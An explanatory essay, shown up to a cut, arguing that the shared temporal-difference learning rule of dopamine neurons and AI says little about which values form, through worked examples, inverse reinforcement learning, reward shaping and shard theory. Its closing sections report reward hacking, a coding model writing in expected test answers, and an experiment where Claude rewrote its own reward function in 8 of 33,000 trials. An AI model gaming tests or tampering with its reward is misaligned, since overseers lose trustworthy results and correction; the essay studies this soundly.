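# Why shared learning rules between brains and AI say little about which values form

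## The dopamine finding, Marr's three levels, and three meanings of value

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method from computer science for learning to predict future reward by correcting each prediction with the next one. In the 1990s, neuroscientists and modelers noticed a close resemblance, called the dopamine match here, between the method's correction term and the firing of many dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. These neurons briefly change their firing when reward turns out better or worse than expected.

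Engineers train some AI systems with TD learning or close relatives of it, so the dopamine finding raises the question of whether sharing a learning rule with brains tells us what an AI system will care about. Brain-based theories of AI values infer how AI systems acquire values from how brains do, and a shared learning rule seems to support them. How much it supports them depends on what exactly the two kinds of learner share. A learning rule is the procedure by which a learner changes itself after experience, whatever the experience is about.

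### The TD error

A learner passes through a series of situations, called "states", and in each one receives a number, the reward, which may be zero. For every state, it keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect from there on. Together, these estimates form its value function, written V.

Checking such an estimate seems to require patience. The learner would have to wait until all the later rewards had come in, and remember meanwhile which estimates to adjust. TD learning avoids the wait by using the fact that correct estimates must agree with each other from one moment to the next: what I expect from here should equal what I get here plus what I expect from the next state. Where the two sides differ, the learner has an error it can use at once:

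δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ (delta) is the TD error, which neuroscientists usually call the reward prediction error. The reward received in the present state is r, V(now) is the estimate for that state, and V(next) is the estimate for the state that follows. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook from the Gershman Lab, offers one interpretation of γ. If a creature has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step, discounting weights each future reward by the chance that the creature lives to collect it. After each step, the learner multiplies δ by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(now), so a positive error raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it.

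In a simple example, a light is followed by a drop of juice. The juice is a reward of 1, and γ is 1, so delayed rewards are not discounted. The trial has three states, which are waiting, light, and juice time. V is 0 after the trial ends. The example also holds V at 0 during the wait, because nothing then signals that the light is about to come on. When the light comes on, "now" is the wait and "next" is the light.

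| Moment | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, light comes on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First trial, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| After training, light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After training, juice withheld | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The error has moved from the juice to the light. With a learning rate of one half, the surprise at the juice on the first trial raises V(juice time) from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, the learner moves from the light, with an estimate of 0, to juice time, with an estimate of 0.5. The resulting error of 0.5 raises V(light) to 0.25, although the light itself brought no reward. The juice, now half expected, produces an error of only 0.5. On the third trial, the light produces an error of 0.25 as it comes on. With enough trials, both estimates settle at 1, and the only remaining error occurs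 when the light comes on.

### The recordings

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this arithmetic with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons were in two regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and were recorded while the animals were awake and working for food or drink. In one task, a monkey without prior training had to touch a lever after a small light appeared. Over several days it learned to reach for the lever as soon as the light came on.

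Three firing patterns matched the equation. Before learning, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward arrived. After learning, the burst came at the light instead, and juice that arrived on schedule no longer changed the firing. When a trained monkey responded wrongly and got no juice, the firing dropped well below its resting rate at the time the juice would normally have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no other event in between, so the brain must have been keeping track of when the juice was due.

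Schultz's recordings had puzzled people. According to Niv's *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, the dominant view had been that dopamine was simply the brain's signal for reward, but these neurons stopped responding to a reward just as the monkeys began to lick and reach in anticipation of it. The British Neuroscience Association credits Peter Dayan, then at the Salk Institute in California, with realizing that the recordings looked like the reward prediction error familiar from artificial intelligence. The resemblance was not entirely a coincidence, because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who brought TD methods into psychology in the early 1980s, were inspired by data on how animals learn to predict. The algorithm therefore fitted animal behavior partly by design, but its fit to the firing of particular cells was a discovery.

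To compare the two more closely, Schultz and colleagues ran a simulation with one cue at time step 10, a second at step 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. Over the trials, the error moved from the reward to the first cue, and withholding the reward produced a large negative error, as in the recordings. Niv notes that the burst in real neurons also moves to an earlier signal if that signal reliably comes before the light.

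The burst also depends on timing. It returned when experimenters gave an expected drop of juice half a second early or late.

Later experiments also measured the size of these responses. In the studies that Niv reviews, the burst at a cue grows with the size and probability of the reward it predicts, and shrinks as the delay before the reward gets longer, as discounting implies. The fit is imperfect, because the dips are smaller than the bursts. Niv attributes this to the cells' low resting rate, which leaves them little room to fire less.

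The match was clearly limited from the start. Each response reported in the 1997 article occurred in 55 to 80 percent of the neurons, so the finding describes many dopamine neurons, not all of them. The same neurons also responded to novel stimuli, though most did so only for the first few presentations. There is, however, causal evidence for the match. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) cites experiments in which artificially stimulating dopamine neurons drove learning, but notes that other results have challenged the simple view that dopamine is only a reward prediction error.

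In the recordings, the bursts for a morsel of apple and a sip of juice were indistinguishable. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth, both unpleasant, produced no such burst. So the signal is a single number that encodes how much better than expected things turned out, but not what the good thing was.

### Marr's three levels

The match links an equation to a group of cells. To say what kind of link this is, researchers often turn to the neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980), who argued that we must explain any information-processing system at three levels to understand it completely. Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to illustrate them.

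The computational level concerns what a device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition.

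The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. One can write the prices in decimal digits, add the rightmost column first, and carry the tens. Using Roman numerals would give the same total but require a more awkward procedure.

The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr wrote that a child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the cash register, though the child runs it in a brain and the register runs it in wires and transistors. He also mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, the wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe using a standard procedure that never loses.

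Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A system's task and hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but each level leaves a wide choice open. His warning that people often explain observations at the wrong level applies here.

The TD rule belongs to Marr's algorithmic level because it is a procedure for improving predictions, as carrying digits is a procedure for adding. The dopamine neurons belong to the implementational level, as does the striatum, a structure deep in the brain to which many of them send their output. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on reinforcement learning (the family of methods that includes TD learning) gives the usual account, in which dopamine conveys something like the error, connections between the cortex and the striatum change in response, and the striatum appears to hold the estimates or the choices built on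 them. The dopamine finding therefore matches a known algorithm to known tissue. An AI system that uses TD learning and the brain run roughly the same algorithm on different hardware, just as the register and the child do.

Reinforcement-learning theory also defines a problem, which is how to predict or maximize future reward, so many people regard it as the "poster child" for all three of Marr's levels. In *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, however, Niv and Langdon (2016) find open questions at each level.

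### Reward, value function and values

Much confusion about the match comes from the word "value," which can mean a reward, an estimate of future reward, or something a person holds dear. A result about one of these can be mistaken for a result about another.

The learning rule takes reward, r, as an input, but a separate reward function, which maps situations to reward, determines which events make r large. In engineered systems, Schultz and colleagues observed, "design goals" determine the equivalent of rewards and punishments. In animals, much of the reward function comes from innate reward circuitry, which is genetically specified, lies largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and makes some things rewarding without prior learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists sugar, water, pain and some social signals among the things that are good or bad for an animal from the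 outset. It also notes that cognitive scientists commonly take the reward function for granted, even though changing the definition of reward will lead to extremely different behavior with the same algorithm in the same environment.

The value function is the learner's prediction of reward. In the worked example, the light provides no drink, so its reward is 0, but after training its value is 1. Niv uses money to illustrate how far such learning extends. Banknotes are neither food nor shelter, but people learn that they lead to both. Once a cue predicts reward, it can support new learning almost as if it were a reward itself.

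Values, in the sense that matters for the question about AI, are what an agent cares about and acts for. A parent's concern for a child and a commitment to honesty are both values in this sense. No symbol in the equation is defined this way. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether one of the symbols nevertheless represents such values, and settling that takes an argument, because the name "value function" is not evidence that the function represents what an agent cares about.

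The three meanings of value can differ in a thirsty animal. Schultz and colleagues warned that a learner with only the error signal may learn to approach food when it needs water, because the error is a single number that doesn't record which reward produced it. Suppose a hungry monkey has learned that a light predicts food, so V(light) is 1. The experimenters then let it eat its fill of dry food and take away its water. Food now gives it a reward of, say, 0, and it cares about getting a drink. But if the monkey relies only on its stored estimates, V(light) is still 1 when the light next comes on.

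The estimate also takes time to catch up. With a learning rate of one half, the first disappointing meal produces an error of −1 and lowers V(juice time), now the time when food arrives, to 0.5. V(light) doesn't change until the next trial, when it falls to 0.75. Meanwhile, the monkey may keep approaching the food out of habit.

Thirst is a temporary want, very different from a commitment to honesty. Real animals also have other ways of choosing, some of which adjust to present needs much faster than stored estimates can. But someone who knew only V(light) would conclude that the monkey wanted food.

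## The argument that a shared learning rule leaves values open

Two learners can correct their predictions in exactly the same way and still pursue different things. This possibility underlies an argument against inferring an AI system's values from the dopamine match. The argument has four steps:

1. The match concerns how a learner corrects its predictions.
2. The correction takes reward as an input and works with any reward function.
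3. What the learner comes to predict and choose depends on the reward function, on the environment, and on how the learner generalizes to situations it hasn't met.
4. So the match doesn't settle which values form.

The people who hold the separate premises wrote for other purposes, and it would be wrong to credit any of them with the whole argument.

### Who holds which premise

Neuroscientists widely accept that dopamine matches the learning rule in how predictions are corrected. Niv cites regressions by Bayer and colleagues, who found that a dopamine response depends on an average of earlier rewards in which older rewards count exponentially less. A learner that corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of each error weights past rewards in the same way. With a learning rate of one half, the latest reward makes up half of the estimate, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Some open disputes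 are also about the correction. Recordings in monkeys and in rats conflict on whether the error is calculated from the best action available next or from the action the animal goes on to take, but the reward term r has the same place in both versions of the equation.

The theory puts almost no condition on what the reward r is. Barto, one of the two people who brought TD methods into psychology, made this point with Singh and Lewis in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). They wrote that reward functions "determine the problem" a learner is trying to solve, while the theory and its algorithms are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", except that rewards must be bounded. They saw this as a strength, because one theory can then cover hunger, addictive drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain, but also as a weakness, because it puts off the question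 of what rewards are.

*Where does value come from?*, by the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, describes the same gap in accounts of animal behavior. In a video game, the program gives the learner points, but nothing in nature does that. An animal senses the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace as it senses everything else, and has to turn it into a reward itself. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

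Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, gives a blunter example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A program like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. He argues that if its programmers swapped the signs, it would get better and better at losing, and that trying to lose at Reversi is a completely different game. Byrnes complains that researchers in both AI and neuroscience study at length how reward updates a learner but say little about what the reward function should be or is. He is writing about how to design reward functions, though, and doesn't use the example to assess the dopamine match.

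Singh and colleagues also accept part of the third premise. They proposed that an evolved reward function captures what is constant across a species' environments, while the value function captures what is particular to an individual animal's environment. The mathematics of TD learning supports their claims about reward and environment, but generalization needs a separate argument.

### Where the estimates settle

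Take a learner that keeps to one policy, meaning one way of choosing an action in each state, and that stores a separate estimate for every state, as if in a table. Its estimates stop drifting when the average TD error in each state is zero. In every state, then:

V(now) = r + γ × (average of V(next))

There is one such equation per state, and matrix notation stacks them into a single line:

V = r + γPV

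Here V and r are columns of numbers, with one entry per state. P is a square table of probabilities. The entry in a given row and column is the chance that the learner, following its policy, moves from the row's state to the column's state. Collecting the V terms on one side gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Hence:

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1 and equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, where P² holds the probabilities of being in each state two steps from now, P³ three steps from now, and so on. Each entry is therefore the number of visits that a learner starting in one state can expect to make to another, with later visits counting for less. The value of the starting state is the sum of the rewards in all states, each multiplied by the expected visits to that state.

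The learning rate no longer appears in the formula because it multiplies an error of zero. It still affects how the learner arrives at its estimates, and Niv notes that these reach the correct values if the learning rate shrinks as experience accumulates.

The final value estimates also don't depend on the TD rule. A learner could instead use Monte Carlo averaging, which means waiting until each trial ends, adding up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and averaging these totals over many trials. V is by definition the expected total, so the average approaches the same V. A TD learner and a Monte Carlo learner with the same rewards and surroundings therefore finish with the same estimates, although only the TD learner has anything like the dopamine signal. Two TD learners with different rewards generally finish with different estimates.

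This result assumes plenty of experience. Suppose a learner has visited a pond four times and met a companion there on three of them, for a reward of 1 each time. It came by way of a hill only once, on the visit when the companion was absent. With γ at 0.9, Monte Carlo averaging gives the hill a value of 0, because no reward followed on that visit. TD learning, replaying the same four trips until its estimates stop changing, gives the pond 0.75 and the hill 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP* explains that TD learning on a fixed set of data reaches the values that would be correct if the world behaved exactly as the data suggest. A variant in *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) corrects for actions that the sample contains too often or too rarely, and it came closer to the true values than standard TD learning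 on three test tasks. So the learning rule matters when experience is limited, but the difference shrinks as experience accumulates.

### Food and a companion

At a fork in a path, left leads to food and right leads to a companion. Each is one step away, the trial ends there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Learners A and B use the same TD rule with the same learning rate, but A's reward is 1 for food and 0 for the companion, while B's is 0.2 for food and 1 for the companion. At the fork, the value of each option is 0.9 times the reward at its end, multiplied by the chance of finding it there.

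| Learner | Left, to the food | Right, companion always there | Right, companion there one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

If the companion is always there, A goes left and B goes right. Someone who knew exactly how they learn, but not their reward functions, could not have predicted which way each would go.

If the companion is there only one time in ten, P changes and r stays the same. Going right is now worth only 0.09 to B, so B goes left, as A does. B would go right again if the companion were there more than one time in five. It seems natural to say that B still cares more about company than about food, since company is still five times as rewarding to it. But at the fork B estimates a higher value for going left, and an observer would see both animals go for food.

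The discount factor also matters, and unlike the learning rate it remains in the formula. Suppose the companion is always there but four steps away, while the food is still one step away. With γ at 0.9, the companion is worth about 0.66 to B and the food 0.18. With γ at 0.5, the companion is worth about 0.06 and the food 0.1, so B chooses food. We can know that a learner computes a TD error without knowing how steeply it discounts future rewards.

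Singh and colleagues simulated a larger version of this comparison. Their agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating made it not hungry for one step, and each such step added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of one in ten at each step. The researchers gave the agent 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They used the same update equation throughout, a close relative of TD learning called Q-learning, but adjusted the learning rate and the amount of random exploration to suit each reward function.

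Over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent stayed hydrated but ate too little. The best reward function penalized thirst, although water had no direct effect on fitness, and it outperformed every one that tracked fitness alone. The penalty also had to be about the right size. The experiment used a toy world, but it shows that one update equation can work with thousands of reward functions and produce quite different behavior.

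### New situations

The formula for V assumed a table with an entry for every state. Real learners meet situations that match no entry, and their estimates there depend on how they generalize from what they learned elsewhere.

Suppose a light and a tone always come on together, followed by a reward of 1. One learner treats the pair as a single cue and learns that it is worth 1. Another adds up separate predictions for the light and the tone, as in the version of TD learning that Sutton and Barto proposed for animals, and settles at 0.5 for each. Both learners now predict every training trial perfectly, so neither has an error left to learn from. When the tone then sounds alone, the first learner has no estimate for it and predicts 0, while the second predicts 0.5. Niv remarks that adding predictions is not the only way to combine them, or necessarily the most sensible.

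The learning rate matters again here. If the light is bright and the second learner learns about it three times as fast as about the tone, its values settle at 0.75 for the light and 0.25 for the tone. This is one of several ways the details of a learning rule can affect what a learner comes to value, so the third premise does not mean that the rule never matters.

The formula is also about estimates, while the argument's conclusion is about what an agent cares about. This gap matters little to the argument, because A and B differ in their rewards, estimates and behavior, and so differ in their values if values depend on any of these. To reject the conclusion, one would have to hold that the learning rule itself produces some value, whatever the reward function.

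### Reinforcement learning as a theory of goals

Reward is a candidate for such a value, since reinforcement learning belongs to Marr's computational level as well as the algorithmic one. Niv and Langdon call it "a computational theory of reward optimization". Niv argues that this objective is worth taking seriously in animals because evolution shaped behavior through its effects on fitness, so it is reasonable to treat some behaviors as near-optimal solutions to some problem. On this view, if brains and machines both maximize reward, a shared learning rule does give them a shared aim.

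However, they would share only the form of an aim. "Maximize the discounted sum of r" doesn't specify r, and A and B both follow it while walking in opposite directions. Similarly, Marr's conditions explain why every cash register adds, whether in a bakery or a shoe shop, but no one could work out the price of a loaf from them. The shared form does imply that two reward maximizers will both approach cues that predict reward and prefer a reward now to the same reward later. But these facts describe only how an agent pursues whatever rewards it, and they would hold equally for an agent that loves company and one that loves food.

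The recordings also support the maximizing part less directly than the predicting part. The TD rule for V evaluates a policy, and a learner can apply it even to events it can't influence, as when food follows a bell whatever the animal does. Choosing good actions requires an additional learning process. In one common design, called actor-critic, one component (the critic) learns V, and the same error trains a second component (the actor) to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Niv notes that such methods are not, in general, guaranteed to reach the best policy.

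Some researchers doubt that brains maximize reward. Juechems and Summerfield build on older theories in which an animal tries to keep its body near setpoints, or desired internal states, and reward is whatever brings it closer to them. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of food reduces this to 3 and a unit of water to about 2.24, so water is more than five times as rewarding as food until the balance changes. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. If they are right, brains and machines could share a learning rule and even a drive toward setpoints, but what they cared about would still depend on where those setpoints were.

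Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, modeled an agent without using reward. They tested it on the mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The simulated agent minimized its free energy, roughly the mismatch between what it senses and what its internal model predicts. It reproduced the behavior that reinforcement learning finds, though the equations contained no term for reward, value or utility. The simulation is a proof of concept and not evidence that brains work this way, but it weakens the case for inferring that a brain maximizes reward because its behavior looks reward-maximizing.

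### Working backward from behavior

A learner's behavior, like its learning rule, does not generally determine its reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer an agent's reward function from its choices, assuming that it chooses optimally. Their main difficulty was that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same choices.

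The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition. Always choosing an action a₁ is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. P_a₁ and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the two actions, and R is the column of rewards, written r above. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the formula for V again, so the condition is that a₁ leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

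At the fork, with the companion there one time in ten, going left is optimal when the food reward is at least a tenth of the companion reward. A and B both meet this condition, since A's food reward is 1 against a threshold of 0, and B's is 0.2 against a threshold of 0.1. A learner that finds nothing rewarding also meets it, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

Ng and Russell narrowed the choice with rules of thumb. They preferred reward functions that make the observed behavior clearly better than the alternatives, and they penalized large rewards, which favors simple functions that reward only a few states. These preferences are sensible for an engineer who wants a workable reward function, but they are not evidence about the agent. With a suitable penalty, applying them to B's walk to the left would yield a reward for food alone, which is A's reward function.

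The ambiguity goes further, because some changes to a reward function never affect which policy is best. Engineers ran into the question of which changes matter when they added extra rewards to speed up training, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

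Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, and add to each move the reward

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Over a sequence of moves, the bonus for reaching a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state. This term is the same whatever the learner does next, so every policy's value in a state falls by Φ of that state, and the best policy stays the best. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them, only changes of this form preserve the best policy in every environment.

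Suppose B gets such extra rewards, with a potential of 1 for the food and 0 everywhere else. B now gets an extra 0.9 when it sets off toward the food and an extra −1 once there, in addition to its ordinary 0.2 for eating. The left path is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.18, the same as before. If the companion is always there, B still goes right, even though its reward function now gives it a large reward for heading toward food.

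A complete record of a learner's prediction errors would not reveal the extra rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with such rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by the potential. For example, suppose the shaped B starts with every estimate at 0, and an ordinary B starts out expecting food to be worth 1. On a first trip to the left, the shaped B gets an error of 0.9 from the bonus as it sets off. The ordinary B gets the same error, 0.9 × 1 − 0, because it expects food. At the food, the shaped B receives 0.2 − 1, an error of −0.8, and the ordinary B also has an error of −0.8 because it receives 0.2 where it expected 1. Even with a perfect recording of every dopamine neuron, a researcher could not tell an animal that finds approaching food rewarding from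 one born expecting food to be more rewarding than it is.

More varied observations do narrow the range of possible reward functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for agents that choose with some randomness, one can recover the reward function up to a constant by watching the same agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. At the fork, making the companion reliable is enough to tell A from B, because B then turns right and A does not. Changing the discount factor distinguishes the shaped B from the ordinary B. If γ falls to 0.4 while the bonus and the charge stay the same, the shaped B values left at 0.58 and right at 0.4, so it goes for the food. The ordinary B values left at 0.08 and right at 0.4, so it still goes to the companion.

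*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general terms why data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity about an agent's reward function. Methods that use such data work by observing a particular agent under different conditions. The temporal-difference (TD) error has the same form under every candidate reward function, so knowing that form rules out none of them.

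## Shard theory: human learning as evidence about AI values

The brain's learning rule is only part of the evidence that brains offer about how values form. In 2022 Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed studying the whole process by which a child comes to care about things, because they expected AI systems to acquire values in a similar way. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) develops the proposal in a series of essays. The proposal makes a much better case for brain-based theories of AI values than the match between dopamine signals and AI learning rules does, partly because it relies so little on that match.

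### What the theory assumes

Shard theory starts from three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the outer layer that does much of our perceiving and planning, starts out mostly random. The genome lays out its regions, but experience fills in nearly all of the detailed wiring. In a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Pope added that the genome wires some behavior directly, such as the heartbeat and probably the flinch away from pain.

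The second assumption is that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts when it is wrong. This requires no reward, because the input itself shows whether the prediction was right. Over time the brain builds a world model, a learned picture of what exists and what leads to what.

The third is that the brain does some reinforcement learning. Innate reward circuitry responds to simple things like the taste of sugar, or perhaps a smiling face, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward. Working out which thoughts and actions to strengthen is called credit assignment.

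CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary, describes shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement events form. In its example, a friend's smile triggers someone's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or telling a joke, and a friendship shard begins to grow. A shard is "contextually activated" because it affects choices only in some situations. A friendship shard might strongly influence someone when a friend calls but hardly at all during an exam. Pope and Turner think human values are these influences, so a person has many values, which can conflict, and no single quantity to maximize.

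### From grabbing juice to planning for it

The main example in the essays is a baby with a pouch of juice. Innate circuits reward the taste of sugar, but the baby doesn't yet know what juice is.

The learned behavior begins as something close to a reflex. The baby waves its arms, happens to get the juice pouch into its mouth, and tastes sugar. Credit assignment strengthens whatever the baby was doing just before, so it becomes more likely to grab the next pouch that appears in front of it. At this stage the baby has a rule like "if there is juice in front of me, grab it" but nothing we would call a goal.

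Later rewards add more rules. When the pouch is off to one side, the baby gets the juice only after turning its head, so turning toward juice becomes more likely too. Another time it has to crawl to the pouch, and crawling toward juice becomes more likely. Each rule applies in its own situation, and together they form a juice shard.

Meanwhile, the baby has been building a world model through prediction. It learns, without being rewarded for it, that things still exist when they are out of sight and that the kitchen is behind the door. Once it can imagine going through the door and finding juice, the thought of juice can influence it much as the sight of juice did. The baby then favors going to the kitchen, and if the plan works, the reward strengthens this way of choosing plans. The baby can now find another route when the door is shut, which it could not do by reflex.

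The child comes to want juice rather than reward because the rewards arrived while it was looking at juice, reaching for it and, later, imagining it. Credit assignment can strengthen only thoughts that occurred, and the child had no thoughts about reward, so it learned to choose plans by whether they lead to juice. If an older child were offered an electrode that triggered the same reward circuits without juice, the juice shard would not support accepting it, because the imagined outcome contains no juice.

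A simple learning rule shows how this can work. Let h stand for the strength of the baby's tendency to grab a pouch it sees, and let the probability of grabbing be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

After each grab, h changes by

α × R × (1 − p)

where R is the reward from the sugar and α is the learning rate. This is a small instance of REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a learner's tendencies to act directly from the reward it gets. If h starts at 0, the baby grabs half the time. With α and R both at 1, one rewarded grab raises h to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, and a second raises the probability to 0.71. The reward only scales the size of the change. It isn't among the things the baby sees, and the rule that the baby ends up with, to grab pouches, doesn't mention it.

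This rule doesn't use reward predictions or a TD error. Its reward signal, R, is as large for the hundredth pouch as for the first, whereas the dopamine neurons in Schultz's monkeys stopped responding to juice that arrived on schedule. The recordings are evidence that the brain doesn't learn this way, but a learner that did would still form a juice shard. Shard theory assumes that reward strengthens whatever led to it, which can happen under many rules besides TD learning. When Filan restated the theory's assumptions, he said he didn't know which reinforcement learning algorithm was involved, "but some kind of learning based on reinforcements", and Pope agreed.

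Pope added a learned value function to shard theory, so a sound that always comes before a dog's treat becomes rewarding in itself. The match between dopamine activity and the TD rule supports this part of the theory. But Monte Carlo averaging would also give the sound a value, so the theory could keep its learned value function without the TD rule.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, one of the essays by Pope and colleagues, extends the lesson of the juice example to AI. He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that neural network agents trained by reinforcement learning will not come to care mainly about their reward signal. He also argues that it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is.

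To make clear what he is denying, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Someone who would rather have the feeling of eating pizza than the pizza meets this definition, at least for pizza. Turner thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry, and he concludes that people care somewhat about their own experience. But he doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's reward prediction error, so this choice doesn't show that people seek the error signal.

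Turner's main example for AI is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is handling trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its ways of recognizing, picking up and throwing away trash. Later it may learn what the button does. Turner argues that by then the robot has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

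Many people expect the opposite because theorems show that certain algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the learner tries everything. He imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration repeatedly updates the estimates for all states, so the drug's high value spreads from state to state until it reaches the learner's own, and the learner sets off to get the drug. Real people often never try the drug, so their estimates never rise. The assumption wouldn't hold for a real AI either, because trying every action would soon destroy it.

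Another common argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner objects that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't care about that above all else. Selection also favors anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

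Turner's claim is narrower than his essay's title suggests. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which don't use a model of the world to plan. He accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, would maximize its reward, because by definition it plans to do so. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the pseudonymous writer Gwern told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that looks ahead and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward clearly pursues reward in some sense. Critics also pointed out that people plan with models of the world, so a claim limited to model-free learners may not cover the human case that inspired it.

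Byrnes would weaken the claim that an agent "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily try". He argues that if an agent's first few rewards all come with completed tasks, it may end up wanting the completed task, the reward, or both, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants the completed task may then avoid situations where it would get the reward without completing the task, just as a person may avoid addictive drugs to protect what they care about now.

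Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, doubted that this would work in practice. He thought that avoiding such situations could keep an agent focused on the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. In a system that people train by rating its answers, the ratings will often differ slightly from what makes an answer good. An agent that looks for the answer that will get the highest rating would then be rated slightly higher almost every time. Byrnes replied that a small advantage doesn't always determine what an agent learns, because other factors also shape training, such as regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions. The critics have shown that whether reward becomes the goal depends on the algorithm and on how closely reward follows the task, but they have not shown that it must.

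Turner revised his view in 2025 and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Children care about friends and games long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but a language model is trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, which by Turner's own argument can strengthen them.

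Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from "reward hacking" such as a coding model writing in the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Such a model has found a loophole in the task, but this alone doesn't show whether it cares about reward. As evidence for his prediction, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The result fits his view but doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward, since it might have left its reward function alone for other reasons. Turner himself notes that different motives can produce the same behavior.

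### What genes can build into the brain

According to shard theory, innate rewards are crude. Turner argues that the genome can't specify more precise circuits, such as one that rewards helping one's family or punishes thoughts of death, and he uses a problem in AI to explain why.

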